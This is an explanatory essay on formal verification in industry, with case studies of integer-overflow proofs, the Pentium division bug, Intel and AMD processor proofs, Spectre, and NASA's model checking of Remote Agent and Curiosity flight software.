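# The Industrial Track Record of Formal Verification and Its Lessons for AI

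## What a verification claim says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to show that hardware or software meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Chip makers, railway suppliers, aircraft manufacturers and cloud companies have used the technique, usually on a small, critical part of a larger product. One of the more ambitious examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, most of which are covered by proof.

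A proof covers every possible input, while testing, the usual alternative, covers only the inputs somebody chose. The paper *seL4*, which reports the kernel's proof, illustrates the difference with one line of C: if x is less than y, compute x/y, otherwise compute y/x. Two tests (x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16) execute every line and take every branch. Both divisions can still be by zero, one when x = 0 and y = −1, the other when x = −1 and y = 0.

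AI systems now write many such proofs, so reading them matters more. In *The proof is in the spec*, an essay from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model. A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. People still have to judge whether the definitions match the real program and whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

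### Five parts and one line of code

A claim that a system "is verified" has five parts: a specification, an implementation, a model of the surroundings, a proof and a checker. The implementation is the program text or the circuit design. The model is a mathematical description of whatever the implementation relies on, such as how the processor adds, how memory behaves and what the network may lose. The proof is the argument that the implementation meets the specification if the surroundings behave as the model describes, and the checker is the program that confirms the argument.

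A single line of code has all five. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. To find the midpoint between positions `a` and `b`, most programmers write `(a + b) / 2`. The largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If `a` and `b` are large enough, their sum exceeds that limit and overflows, even though the midpoint would fit.

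Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in the book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained this overflow. So did the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where the fault remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. It appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, a size which Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. Bentley's proof was about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but Bertrand Meyer points out in *Communications of the ACM* that Bentley's original article named "word overflow" among the things the proof had not yet ruled out.

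Testing every pair of 32-bit integers was impractical, since there are 2⁶⁴ of them and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 585 years. Random testing of the line on its own would have worked much better, because roughly half of all non-negative pairs overflow. But people test a binary search by supplying arrays, and nobody had an array big enough to cause the overflow.

### From counterexample to proof

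Suppose an engineer uses SBV, a library for the programming language Haskell, to try to prove that `(a + b) / 2` never overflows when 0 ≤ a ≤ b. SBV passes the claim to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic and similar theories can be satisfied. The proof fails because the solver finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the claim, in which a and b both equal 2,147,483,647. In arithmetic that wraps around, their sum is −2 and half of it is −1, which is not a valid position in a list.

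The usual repair is `a + (b - a) / 2`, and the proof is short enough to do by hand. If 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 2³¹ − 1, then b − a lies between 0 and 2³¹ − 1, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half of that difference is no more than the difference itself, so adding it to a gives at most b, and the addition cannot overflow either. The value is also right. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down,

a + ⌊(b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(2a + b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(a + b)/2⌋,

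because a is a whole number and can move inside the rounding. The solver behind SBV proves the same result for 32-bit integers. Its specification is the naive formula in 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum of two 32-bit numbers always fits.

Without the assumption 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the repaired line can overflow too. In an example from biowpn (2025), *generalizing std midpoint*, a = −1 and b = 2,147,483,647, so the difference is 2³¹ and the line overflows. Binary search satisfies the assumption because its lower position starts at zero and the loop runs only while the lower position does not exceed the upper one. Other callers have no such guarantee. The tutorial for Kani, a verification tool for Rust, points out that every added assumption creates another way to misuse the function. Herring (2019), in a proposal to the C++ standards committee, removed the assumption by computing the difference in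 unsigned arithmetic.

Even the word "midpoint" needs a rounding rule, because the sum may be odd. In the C++ standard, WG21's *26 Algorithms library* defines the midpoint as half the sum, rounded towards a, with no overflow. For a = 3 and b = 0, the repaired formula gives 2, which is correct by the C++ definition, while the naive formula in 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. So the same code meets one reasonable specification and violates another, and no checker can determine which specification is the right one.

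A proof can also succeed because no input satisfies one of its assumptions. Any conclusion follows from such an assumption, so the tool reports success. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks engineers to review assumptions as carefully as code. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into the proof language Lean. The testers supplied a deliberately false step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). One tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable.

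### What the machine does and what people do

The main families of methods differ in how much work they leave to people, and the midpoint shows most of the differences.

Sound static analysis requires the least from its users. It checks program text automatically and misses no error of the kind it covers, but it can raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur. A simple analyser of this kind tracks the range of each value. For non-negative a and b, it computes that a + b may reach 4,294,967,294 and correctly warns of an overflow. For the repaired line, it computes that (b − a)/2 may reach 1,073,741,823 and that a may reach 2,147,483,647, adds the two, and warns again. This second warning is a false alarm because a and b − a cannot both be at their largest, which the analyser misses because it tracks each range separately. People have to sort such alarms or use a slower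 analysis that also records how the values relate.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. The common form for program code is bounded model checking. The tool copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times and turns the result into a large logical formula, which a solver can satisfy only if some input breaks the property. People write a short harness that calls the function on arbitrary inputs, and choose the assumptions, the properties and the bound. The midpoint calculation has no loop, so it is easy to check. Loops make checking harder. Delmas and colleagues tried the method on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which needs at most 93 rounds for 64-bit inputs, and the check had not finished after an hour.

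They then wrote down a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every round, and the check took 0.54 seconds. This step moves toward deductive proof, in which people annotate a program with what each function requires, what it guarantees and what each loop preserves, and a tool reduces the annotations to formulas for an SMT solver. A person, or increasingly an AI assistant, usually has to find the invariant. It is also hard to predict where a solver will fail. The natural guarantee for Euclid's algorithm is that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not confirm it, so Delmas and colleagues settled for the much weaker guarantee that the result is positive.

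A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, is a program in which people or AI write proofs that a small core checks. It can handle almost any property that mathematics can express, but it takes the most labour. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2014), Greenaway, Lim and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that if l is less than r, the computed midpoint is at least l and less than r. Isabelle proved this without human help for natural numbers, which have no upper limit, so a machine checker would have accepted the same reasoning that misled Bentley's readers. For unsigned 32-bit integers, the proof needed the extra assumption that l + r is below 2³², and three experienced verification engineers took a median of ten minutes to complete it.

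Ten minutes is a long time to spend on one line, and refinement can reduce it. Refinement is a proof that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. An abstract binary search might pick any position from a to b. The repaired formula picks one position in that range, so it refines the abstract step, and anything an engineer has proved about the abstract version's search results also holds for the detailed version. AutoCorres, built by Greenaway and colleagues, automates part of this. It generates a version of a C function over natural numbers, together with a proof that the C code refines that version as long as the sum fits in 32 bits. The engineer can then reason about the easier version but still has to show that the sum fits.

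### Absence of crashes and functional correctness

"Verified" may refer to a single property, such as the absence of overflow, or to functional correctness, which means that an implementation does exactly what a full specification of its behaviour requires. Functional correctness is a much stronger claim. For example, a midpoint function that ignores b and returns a never overflows. It also satisfies the statement that Greenaway and colleagues gave to Isabelle, since a is at least a and less than b. A binary search using this function would still find the right element, but it would move through the list one position at a time, and a specification that covers only the search result would allow this.

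Hifitime, a time-keeping library that flew on a Moon landing mission, went through both stages. Its author, who had no substantial background in formal verification, first used Kani to check only that operations do not crash. Even this check exposed eight categories of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. Delmas and colleagues later added specifications of what the operations should compute and found six more bugs. In one, the code subtracted where it should have added, which gave wrong values for negative durations longer than a century. An existing test listed the wrong value as the expected answer, presumably because someone had copied it from the program's output.

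The weaker claim, that a program will not crash, is often the better choice because checking it requires no specification from the user and finds real faults. But a buyer who reads "verified" should ask which properties the proof covers.

### Three ways a verified system can fail

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be right for the proof to mean what it claims. For the midpoint proof in SBV, it includes the solver, the library that translated the question, the compiler and the processor. It also includes the specification and the model, but these go wrong in their own ways, so it helps to distinguish a wrong specification, a wrong model, and a fault in the trusted part, meaning the tools, compiler and hardware.

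If the specification is wrong, a system can satisfy it and still not do what someone wanted. For example, a caller might expect the integer midpoint of 3 and 0 to be 1, but the C++ definition requires 2.

With a wrong model, the real surroundings do something that the mathematical description left out. Bentley's unlimited integers are the plainest case. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, show the same effect with a factorial function in nearly identical text in two languages. For the factorial of 30, Haskell gives the correct 33-digit number, and OCaml, whose ordinary integers have a fixed size, gives an unrelated 18-digit one. Hardware can spring the same surprise. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, discuss the row-hammer attack, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software commonly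 rest on a model in which a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack refutes no theorem, since the theorem was about the model, but it can defeat the machine on the desk. (One could equally blame the chip and call this a fault in the trusted part. The border is not always sharp.)

A fault in the trusted part might be a compiler that mistranslates correct code or a solver that wrongly reports success. The proof checker is usually the least concern. Isabelle's proof-checking core is small, and the *seL4* paper estimates that an independent checker would take only a few hundred lines. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

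*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on how often each kind of failure occurs. It reports 16 bugs in three systems, each of which keeps data consistent across several servers. Two were in specifications. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could let incorrect programs pass. The other eleven were in the thin layer of code between the verified part and the operating system, where the surroundings did not behave as the proof required, so they are best counted as wrong models. One server, for example, crashed because its developers had assumed that a network read always returns a whole request. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Three research prototypes are a small sample, so the exact proportions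 may not hold for other systems.

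## When proof pays for itself in processor design

Processor makers have used formal verification for about three decades, and their record includes unusually clear figures for the cost of both proofs and missed bugs. Much of that record stems from a faulty table in Intel's Pentium, which cost the company $475 million.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's 486 processor used a method much like school long division, producing one binary digit per clock cycle. The Pentium, released in 1993, used SRT division (named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it), which produces two binary digits, or one base-4 digit, per step. Each base-4 digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because digits can be negative, if one is guessed slightly too high, the next can correct it. In decimal, for instance, 29 can be written as 3 tens minus 1.

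Write d for the divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and p for the current remainder. In each step the chip looks up a digit q in a table and computes

new p = 4 × (p − q × d).

The method works as long as p stays between −8/3 × d and 8/3 × d. At the top of that range, only q = 2 keeps p within these limits. Subtracting 2d leaves 2/3 × d, and multiplying by 4 gives 8/3 × d again. Lower down, two digits often work, so the table needs only the first few bits of p and d. The Pentium's table had 16 columns for d and 128 rows for p, each row covering a range of 1/8.

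Intel said in 1994 that a faulty script had left five entries out of the Pentium's lookup table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries. Five cause errors and the other 11 have no effect. The pattern of missing entries suggests a mathematical mistake. To save time, the Pentium's adder does not fully carry its digits, so the remainder used for the lookup can be one row too low. The designers therefore had to lower some of the borders between regions of the table by one row. They seem to have also lowered the top border, which should have stayed in place, so one cell in each of the 16 columns held 0 instead of 2.

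The best-known failure is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. After scaling, the dividend is about 1.0004 and the divisor is just under 1.5. The first eight quotient digits are correct: 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, −2. The remainder is then about 3.94, close to its limit of 4, so the ninth digit must be 2. The chip finds a 0 instead and subtracts nothing. Multiplying the remainder by 4 gives 15.77, but its format covers only −8 to 8, so the value wraps around to −0.23. This loses 16, which at the ninth digit is worth 16 × 2²² / 4⁹ = 256 in the original dividend. The chip has in effect divided 4,195,579 by 3,145,727, and it returns 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045.

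About one random division in nine billion goes wrong, because the chip reaches a bad cell only after several unlucky results in a row from the adder. Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. That autumn Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, and his emails about it spread. Intel calculated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, calculated that a user could meet it every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered to replace every chip.

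Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel on the arithmetic and regards the recall as a huge expense for little benefit. The cost of the recall depended less on the damage the error did than on how easily any owner could reproduce it at home, which matters when estimating what a bug might cost.

Robert Colwell, who led the design of Intel's next processor, says instead that engineers shrank the table late in the project, relying on a faulty proof that testers also trusted. Shirriff finds that this does not fit the chip, which had unused rows. Intel's repair filled every unused cell with 2, which removed the jagged border that the designers had got wrong and made the table's circuitry about a third smaller.

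### Arithmetic proofs at AMD and Intel

According to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), Intel's management reacted by saying "don't ever let this happen again". By 1996 the company was proving properties of its floating-point hardware. Its competitor AMD was also worried about its new processor, the K5, because the existing theory of SRT division did not cover the unusual way it divided.

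To divide by d, the K5 first approximates 1/d and then multiplies. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) illustrates the method in decimal with 430/12. Taking 0.083 for 1/12 and rounding each product to two digits produces the "digits" 36, −0.17, 0.0034 and −0.000067, which add up to 35.833333. The real program, which has 32 lines, looks up an 8-bit approximation of 1/d, refines it twice, computes four such digits and adds them.

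In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) proved that the division program returns the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for all ordinary inputs, and that every intermediate result fits in its register. They used ACL2, a theorem prover that works from a library of facts it has already proved. Much of the labour went into what Moore, in *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, calls "floating-point folklore", facts about rounding that engineers relied on but nobody had written down formally.

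Moore and colleagues describe the theorem's limits. It excludes infinities, signed zeros and the codes for invalid results, which AMD tested exhaustively instead. It also assumes that the adder and multiplier are correct. The division program uses the chip's rounding unit, and the theorem compares the program's output with p/d as rounded by that same unit, so the theorem could hold even if the unit were faulty. The team changed its description of the hardware several times to match the real units, and each time reran the whole proof in about two hours. None of the changes exposed a bug in the division program.

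Later proofs at AMD closed some of these gaps. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* reports that verifying the K5's square root led to a change in the chip's microcode (the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions). His *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* verifies the K7's instructions for multiplication, division and square roots, using a statement of correctness taken from IEEE 754, the published standard for floating-point arithmetic. His *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* covers a later divider of the same family as the Pentium's. Earlier proofs of SRT division had stopped at the algorithm, but this one extended to the detailed circuit description.

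Intel's Itanium processors performed division in software, and Intel published recommended routines for it. In *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms*, Harrison proved all of these routines correct using the proof assistant HOL Light. The work also improved speed, because a better understanding of the theory allowed significantly more efficient routines.

### Replacing tests with proof in the Core i7

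To verify circuits, Intel relied mainly on symbolic trajectory evaluation, a kind of simulation that feeds a circuit variables instead of only zeros and ones. An AND gate with inputs a and b outputs the formula "a and b", so one run covers all four tests of the gate. The method also has a value X, for "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input can't change the result. Engineers can assign X to every signal that should not matter, which keeps the formulas small. If the result is still correct, it is correct for every value those signals could take.

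Proof can cover far more inputs than testing can. A single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Before a chip exists, engineers can test it only in simulation, and a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second. Even at one division per cycle, one such simulator would have needed about a century to run nine billion divisions.

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel verified the execution engine, the part of the processor that computes the result of every microinstruction. Microinstructions are the small steps into which the chip breaks its instructions. Intel had proved parts of the engine correct in earlier processors, starting with a research project on the Pentium Pro. For the Core i7, the team specified and verified more than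 2,700 microinstructions, along with the control logic around them. They verified most of the microinstructions directly by symbolic simulation, but had to break multiplication and division into stages. The control logic proof needed an invariant of roughly 800 parts, which people had to find.

The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at any one time. That is about the size of a normal testing team for such a component, "perhaps slightly on the high side". The paper's title slightly overstates what the project did. Intel dropped the most expensive form of testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and generate random inputs until every one has occurred. It kept simple early tests and some stress tests of the component, and it kept simulating the whole chip.

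Three bugs in the engine reached silicon, the fewest for any major component of the processor. Whole-chip simulation caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of the five came from wrong specifications. In one of these, the specification and the circuit had both inherited an outdated rule from an earlier project, so they matched. The other two were in logic that the team had not yet finished verifying. Kaivola and colleagues report no case in which a completed proof against a correct specification missed a bug.

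They also turned each assumption about the rest of the chip into an automatic check that ran during whole-chip simulation. These checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict, and this technique is probably the easiest part of the project to copy.

### Why hardware came first

Processor design suited proof unusually well. A manufacturer cannot cheaply correct a circuit after selling it. Arithmetic units are self-contained and change little between generations, so Intel could reuse specifications and proof strategies. IEEE 754 already defined the correct results, and the tools automated most of the routine work. In his slides *Formal Verification at Intel*, Harrison likewise points to the greater scope for full automation in hardware.

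One of these conditions failed in parts of the Core i7 project. Internal microinstructions absent from the public manuals often lacked precise documentation, and they took the most effort to specify. Intel has also weakened the case for proof a little by making some errors cheaper to correct. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small changes to its microcode at start-up, and Intel has since used such patches for many problems.

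### The break-even calculation

Proof pays for itself when

In processor design, a proof pays for itself when the reduction in the chance of an escaped bug, multiplied by the cost of that bug, is greater than the cost of the proof minus the cost of the testing it replaces.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why adding proof to full testing tends to look like a poor investment. Good testing finds most of the bugs first and is credited with them, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and a thorough one finds only a few more. Proving half of a component also saves little testing, because testers rely on covering every case they can think of to hit the ones they did not think of.

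If a person-year costs $250,000, the Core i7 proofs cost $5 million. If they replaced $4 million of testing, the extra cost was $1 million. The cost of a bug could be that of the Pentium recall or, in the milder case where engineers find the fault before sale, that of a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the chip. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that a mask set costs tens of millions of dollars at the most advanced sizes, so $30 million is the assumption here.

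| Cost of the escaped bug | Break-even if proof is added to testing ($5 million) | Break-even if proof replaces testing ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, $475 million | 1.1 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| New masks, $30 million | 17 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

So if proof lowers the chance of a Pentium-sized recall by just over one percentage point, it is worth its cost even on top of full testing. Such recalls are rare, though. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium contained 21 known errors, only one of which led to a recall.

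New masks are a much more common expense. The latest industry survey comes from Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, and Wilson Research Group. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the 320 respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure for 2022 was 24%, but Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing it directly with later figures, because the study changed how it recruited respondents in 2024.

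The chance that proof could remove should go into the formula as less than 95%, because chips also go back for faults in power, timing, firmware and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that every formal property can pass and the product can still fail when its parts interact. If one block caused a tenth of these extra rounds, a perfect proof of it would lower the chance of new masks by at most 9.5 percentage points. That would pay for the proof only if it replaced testing instead of adding to it. Delay could change the answer, since a late chip may lose far more in sales than the new masks cost.

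Many chip projects use formal tools, but often modestly. In the 2022 survey, engineers checked formal properties in 35% of designs and ran automatic formal checks in 32%, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported use to ready-made checks, which don't require engineers to write their own specifications. The Core i7 project is therefore a poor guide to typical practice at chip companies.

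### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that steal data by exploiting a technique processors use to save time. A processor predicts which instructions it will need next, runs them early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But any data those instructions fetched stays in the cache, a small fast memory, so later reads of it take less time. An attacker can make the discarded instructions fetch an address that depends on a secret, then time reads to find out which address it was.

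Throughout the attack, the registers and main memory hold exactly what the instruction-set specification requires. The specification defines the results of instructions but not how long a read takes, so the attacks would still have worked even if Intel had proved every instruction correct. This gap in the specification was more serious than those in the Core i7 project because the whole industry had left out the same thing.

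In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) reused the symbolic simulations from Intel's proof tools to look for places where data might leak. They found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution engine, the part of the processor that Intel had been verifying most thoroughly for years.

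## Checking the design of NASA mission software by exhaustive search

A spacecraft's software runs many tasks at once, and they can interrupt one another at almost any point. Some faults appear only when two tasks run their steps in a particular order. Testers seldom control that order, so they can repeat a test a thousand times without seeing the fault. NASA engineers have looked for such faults with model checking, usually using a tool called Spin, which Bell Labs developed in the early 1980s and released for free in 1989.

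### How Spin searches

An engineer first describes the system in Spin's language, Promela, as a set of processes that share variables or send each other messages. A state of this model consists of the point each process has reached, the value of every variable and any messages in transit. Spin starts from the initial state, lets one process take a step, stores the resulting state and continues from there. When it reaches a state it has already stored, or one where no process can move, it backs up to the last state with an untried step. Once no untried steps remain, Spin has covered every interleaving, meaning every order in which the processes could take their steps.

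Storing the states saves a lot of work. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. But each process has only 11 positions, counting the start, so if they share no data there are just 121 states, and Spin explores each once.

Some faults show up in a single state. An assertion (a condition the engineer wrote into the model) may be false, or the processes may be deadlocked, each waiting for another. Spin then prints a counterexample trace, the sequence of steps that led to the fault, which the engineer can replay.

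A requirement such as "whenever a device fails, the tasks using it eventually stop" is harder to check, because no single state can show that the tasks will never stop. But a model with finitely many states can run forever only by revisiting states, so Spin searches for a loop that the model can enter after the failure and in which the tasks never stop. To find one, it converts the negation of the requirement into a small automaton and runs it in step with the model.

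### State explosion

Engineers use the term "state explosion" for the rapid growth in a system's possible states as it gains processes and data. A system of ten processes, each with ten states, can have up to 10¹⁰ combined states. At a million states a second and 100 bytes per state, searching them all would take almost three hours and a terabyte of memory. With 15 such processes, the search would take about 32 years. Adding a single 32-bit counter can multiply the number of states by four billion.

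If two processes take steps that do not affect each other, both orders lead to the same state, so Spin can often reduce the search automatically by trying only one order. People do the rest of the reduction through abstraction, by leaving out variables, limiting the number of tasks or making counters wrap around at a small number. An abstraction can hide a bug if it removes behaviour the real program has, or produce a false alarm if it adds behaviour.

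### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in 1999. It received goals rather than a fixed list of commands, planned how to meet them, carried out the plan and diagnosed failures. In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used Spin to check the core of its Executive, the component that carried out the plans.

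In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to 500 lines of Promela. This took 12 person-weeks, and the verification took about another week. The searches typically needed no more than 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory, because the models had at most about 200,000 states. At the $250,000 per person-year assumed above for Intel's proofs, the modelling would have cost a little under $60,000.

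The model covered how tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft. A task that needs the camera on, for example, first locks that condition so that no other task can turn the camera off. A background process, the daemon, compares the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. The group checked two requirements. Every task must release its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop.

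Spin found four concurrency errors and one harmless inefficiency. In one error, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, leaving the lock in place after the task ended. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruption, but not the release itself. They said testing would probably not have found the four errors. The group had chosen its abstractions by judgement, without proving that they preserved errors, so it may have missed others. But every error it found in the model was also an error in the Lisp code.

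Another of the four errors was in the daemon, which slept after each check until something changed. Before sleeping, it read a counter that went up with every change, to avoid missing one that had come while it was busy. But if a change arrived after the daemon read the counter and before it fell asleep, the daemon missed it. The group suggested putting the counter check and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which no other task can run.

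### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had met 70% of its objectives, and then the Executive stopped responding. The rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Engineers found the cause that afternoon, in a different part of the Executive from the one the Ames group had modelled. Simplified, the faulty task looked like this:

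```
repeat forever:
    if count = event1.count then wait for event1
    count := event1.count
    signal event2
```

A second task did the reverse, waiting for event 2 and signalling event 1. Suppose event 1's counter is 4 and the first task has already recorded that value.

| Step | First task | Second task | Event 1's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals event 2 | Wakes up | 4 |
| 2 | Sees that the counter is still 4 and decides to wait | | 4 |
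| 3 | | Signals event 1, but no task is waiting for it yet | 5 |
| 4 | | Finds no new event 2 and waits for one | 5 |
| 5 | Starts waiting for event 1 | | 5 |

Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send. The first task would have read a 5 and continued if the second had signalled slightly earlier, and the signal would have woken it if it had come slightly later. The daemon had contained the same mistake two years earlier.

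More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not produced this timing, although testing had exposed between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months. On the Friday after the failure, the team ran a new six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. The team had also written a patch, but the mission decided not to send it because it had received little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

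That same Friday, the Ames group obtained the Executive's source code and gave itself the weekend to find the error without help from the people who had already fixed it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they handed these to the others without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the others had written a small model in Java. The group's new tool, Java PathFinder, translated the model into Promela, and Spin found the deadlock.

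This test was not fully independent, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the Executive and a planning process, and people on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that the group came to suspect the code by reading it and used the model checker to confirm the suspicion. Once the suspicious code had been isolated, abstracting it for the model checker took only about two hours.

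As part of that abstraction, the event counter wrapped around after three events. This kept the model small, but nobody had proved that it was safe. The group later built a tool that removes the counters and keeps only facts about them, such as whether the task's count equals the event's count. If the two are equal and a new event arrives, they become unequal. When the remaining facts are not enough to determine the result, the tool makes the model checker try both possibilities. The check can therefore raise false alarms, but it does not leave out anything the real program can do.

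### Choosing what to model

The 1997 analysis could not have caught the flight error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. Nobody had the job of analyzing the rest of the Executive, either. The group was there to evaluate the technology and had neither the mandate nor the staff to verify the whole component.

Model checking can only find faults in code that someone has modelled. Anyone who commissions such an analysis should therefore ask which modules, code version and requirements it covered, and how many tasks it included. It is also worth searching other code for a known fault. If someone had searched the later code for every conditional wait outside a critical section, they would probably have found the Remote Agent's deadlock with far less work than building another model.

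The team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that wrote the flight software for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, chose what to target by starting with records of software failures on earlier missions. Its coding standard contained only rules that addressed one of those failures and that a tool could check. At most 31 of these rules applied to flight code. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on how many times it can repeat.

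Every night the team ran four static analysers over all the code. These tools look for likely bugs and, unlike sound static analysers, can miss some. Their warnings overlapped surprisingly little, which is a good reason to run more than one. In 145 code reviews, engineers worked through about 30,000 tool warnings and 10,000 comments from colleagues, and about 84% of these led to changes.

The team reserved model checking for code where many tasks interact, because Curiosity ran 120 tasks in parallel and such interactions had caused trouble on earlier missions. The team analysed the file system, the data management module and the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. The data management module had about 45,000 lines of C, and the team worked with its designer to write a Spin model of about 1,600 lines. For smaller pieces, a tool extracted the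 model directly from the C code. The team rechecked the file system after every change and often caught new errors. This kept the analysis up to date with the code, which had not happened with the Remote Agent.

Checks of a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use at once show how much labour the extraction tool can save. The algorithm came with a four-page proof. An attempt to reproduce the proof in a theorem prover took several months and revealed that both the algorithm and the proof were wrong. A later check with the specification language TLA+ took less than two days, most of it spent writing the model. With automatic extraction, Spin found the fault in about 12 seconds, although the fault was already known by then.

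Spin exposed several faults in Curiosity's software before launch. The team never tried to model everything, and the successful landing cannot show how much each precaution contributed. *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, by Groce, Havelund and colleagues, cites the tight deadlines and limited resources of JPL's flight projects as constraints on verification.

### Requirements, monitors and drones

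NASA's more recent tools address questions that a design model leaves open, beginning with what the requirements mean. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* gives an example from a set of Lockheed Martin test problems, in which the autopilot must pull up if the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits while the pilot is not in control. If the aircraft exceeds the limits while the pilot is flying, and the pilot then hands over control, whether the autopilot must pull up depends on whether "exceeding" means the moment of crossing the limits or the continuing condition of being beyond them.

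Engineers using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (*FRET*) write requirements in restricted English, and the tool shows their meaning as logic and diagrams. A requirement might read "In flight mode, when the GPS signal is lost, the controller shall within 1 second satisfy autopilot off." *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper about a robot that helps people dress, describes separate fields in each sentence for the mode, condition, component, probability, timing and response. FRET can also check whether any system could meet all the requirements together.

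People still do much of the translation. According to *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), engineers using FRET with CoCoSim, another NASA tool, must rewrite their requirements by hand, match the variables to those in the design and build models for the more complicated requirements. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues used FRET in four case studies and still found it well suited to working out requirements and tracing them into specifications (*Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 2025).

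A requirement can also become a runtime monitor, a small program that watches the system during operation and raises an alarm when the system violates the requirement. The monitor checks only the current run, so it doesn't need a model of all the others. NASA's Copilot language generates monitors in C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program raises exactly the alarms specified in the original description. The team built the tool in just under a year and found several bugs in Copilot itself. For instance, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero in the C code instead of 0.

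Monitors checked in this way have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous changes such as a switch to autopilot without GPS. The proof does not show that a monitor enforces the right rule. It covers only C code compiled without optimisation, so flying an optimised version means trusting the compiler. For the Langley flights, Scott and colleagues added randomised tests for crashes, running time and memory use.

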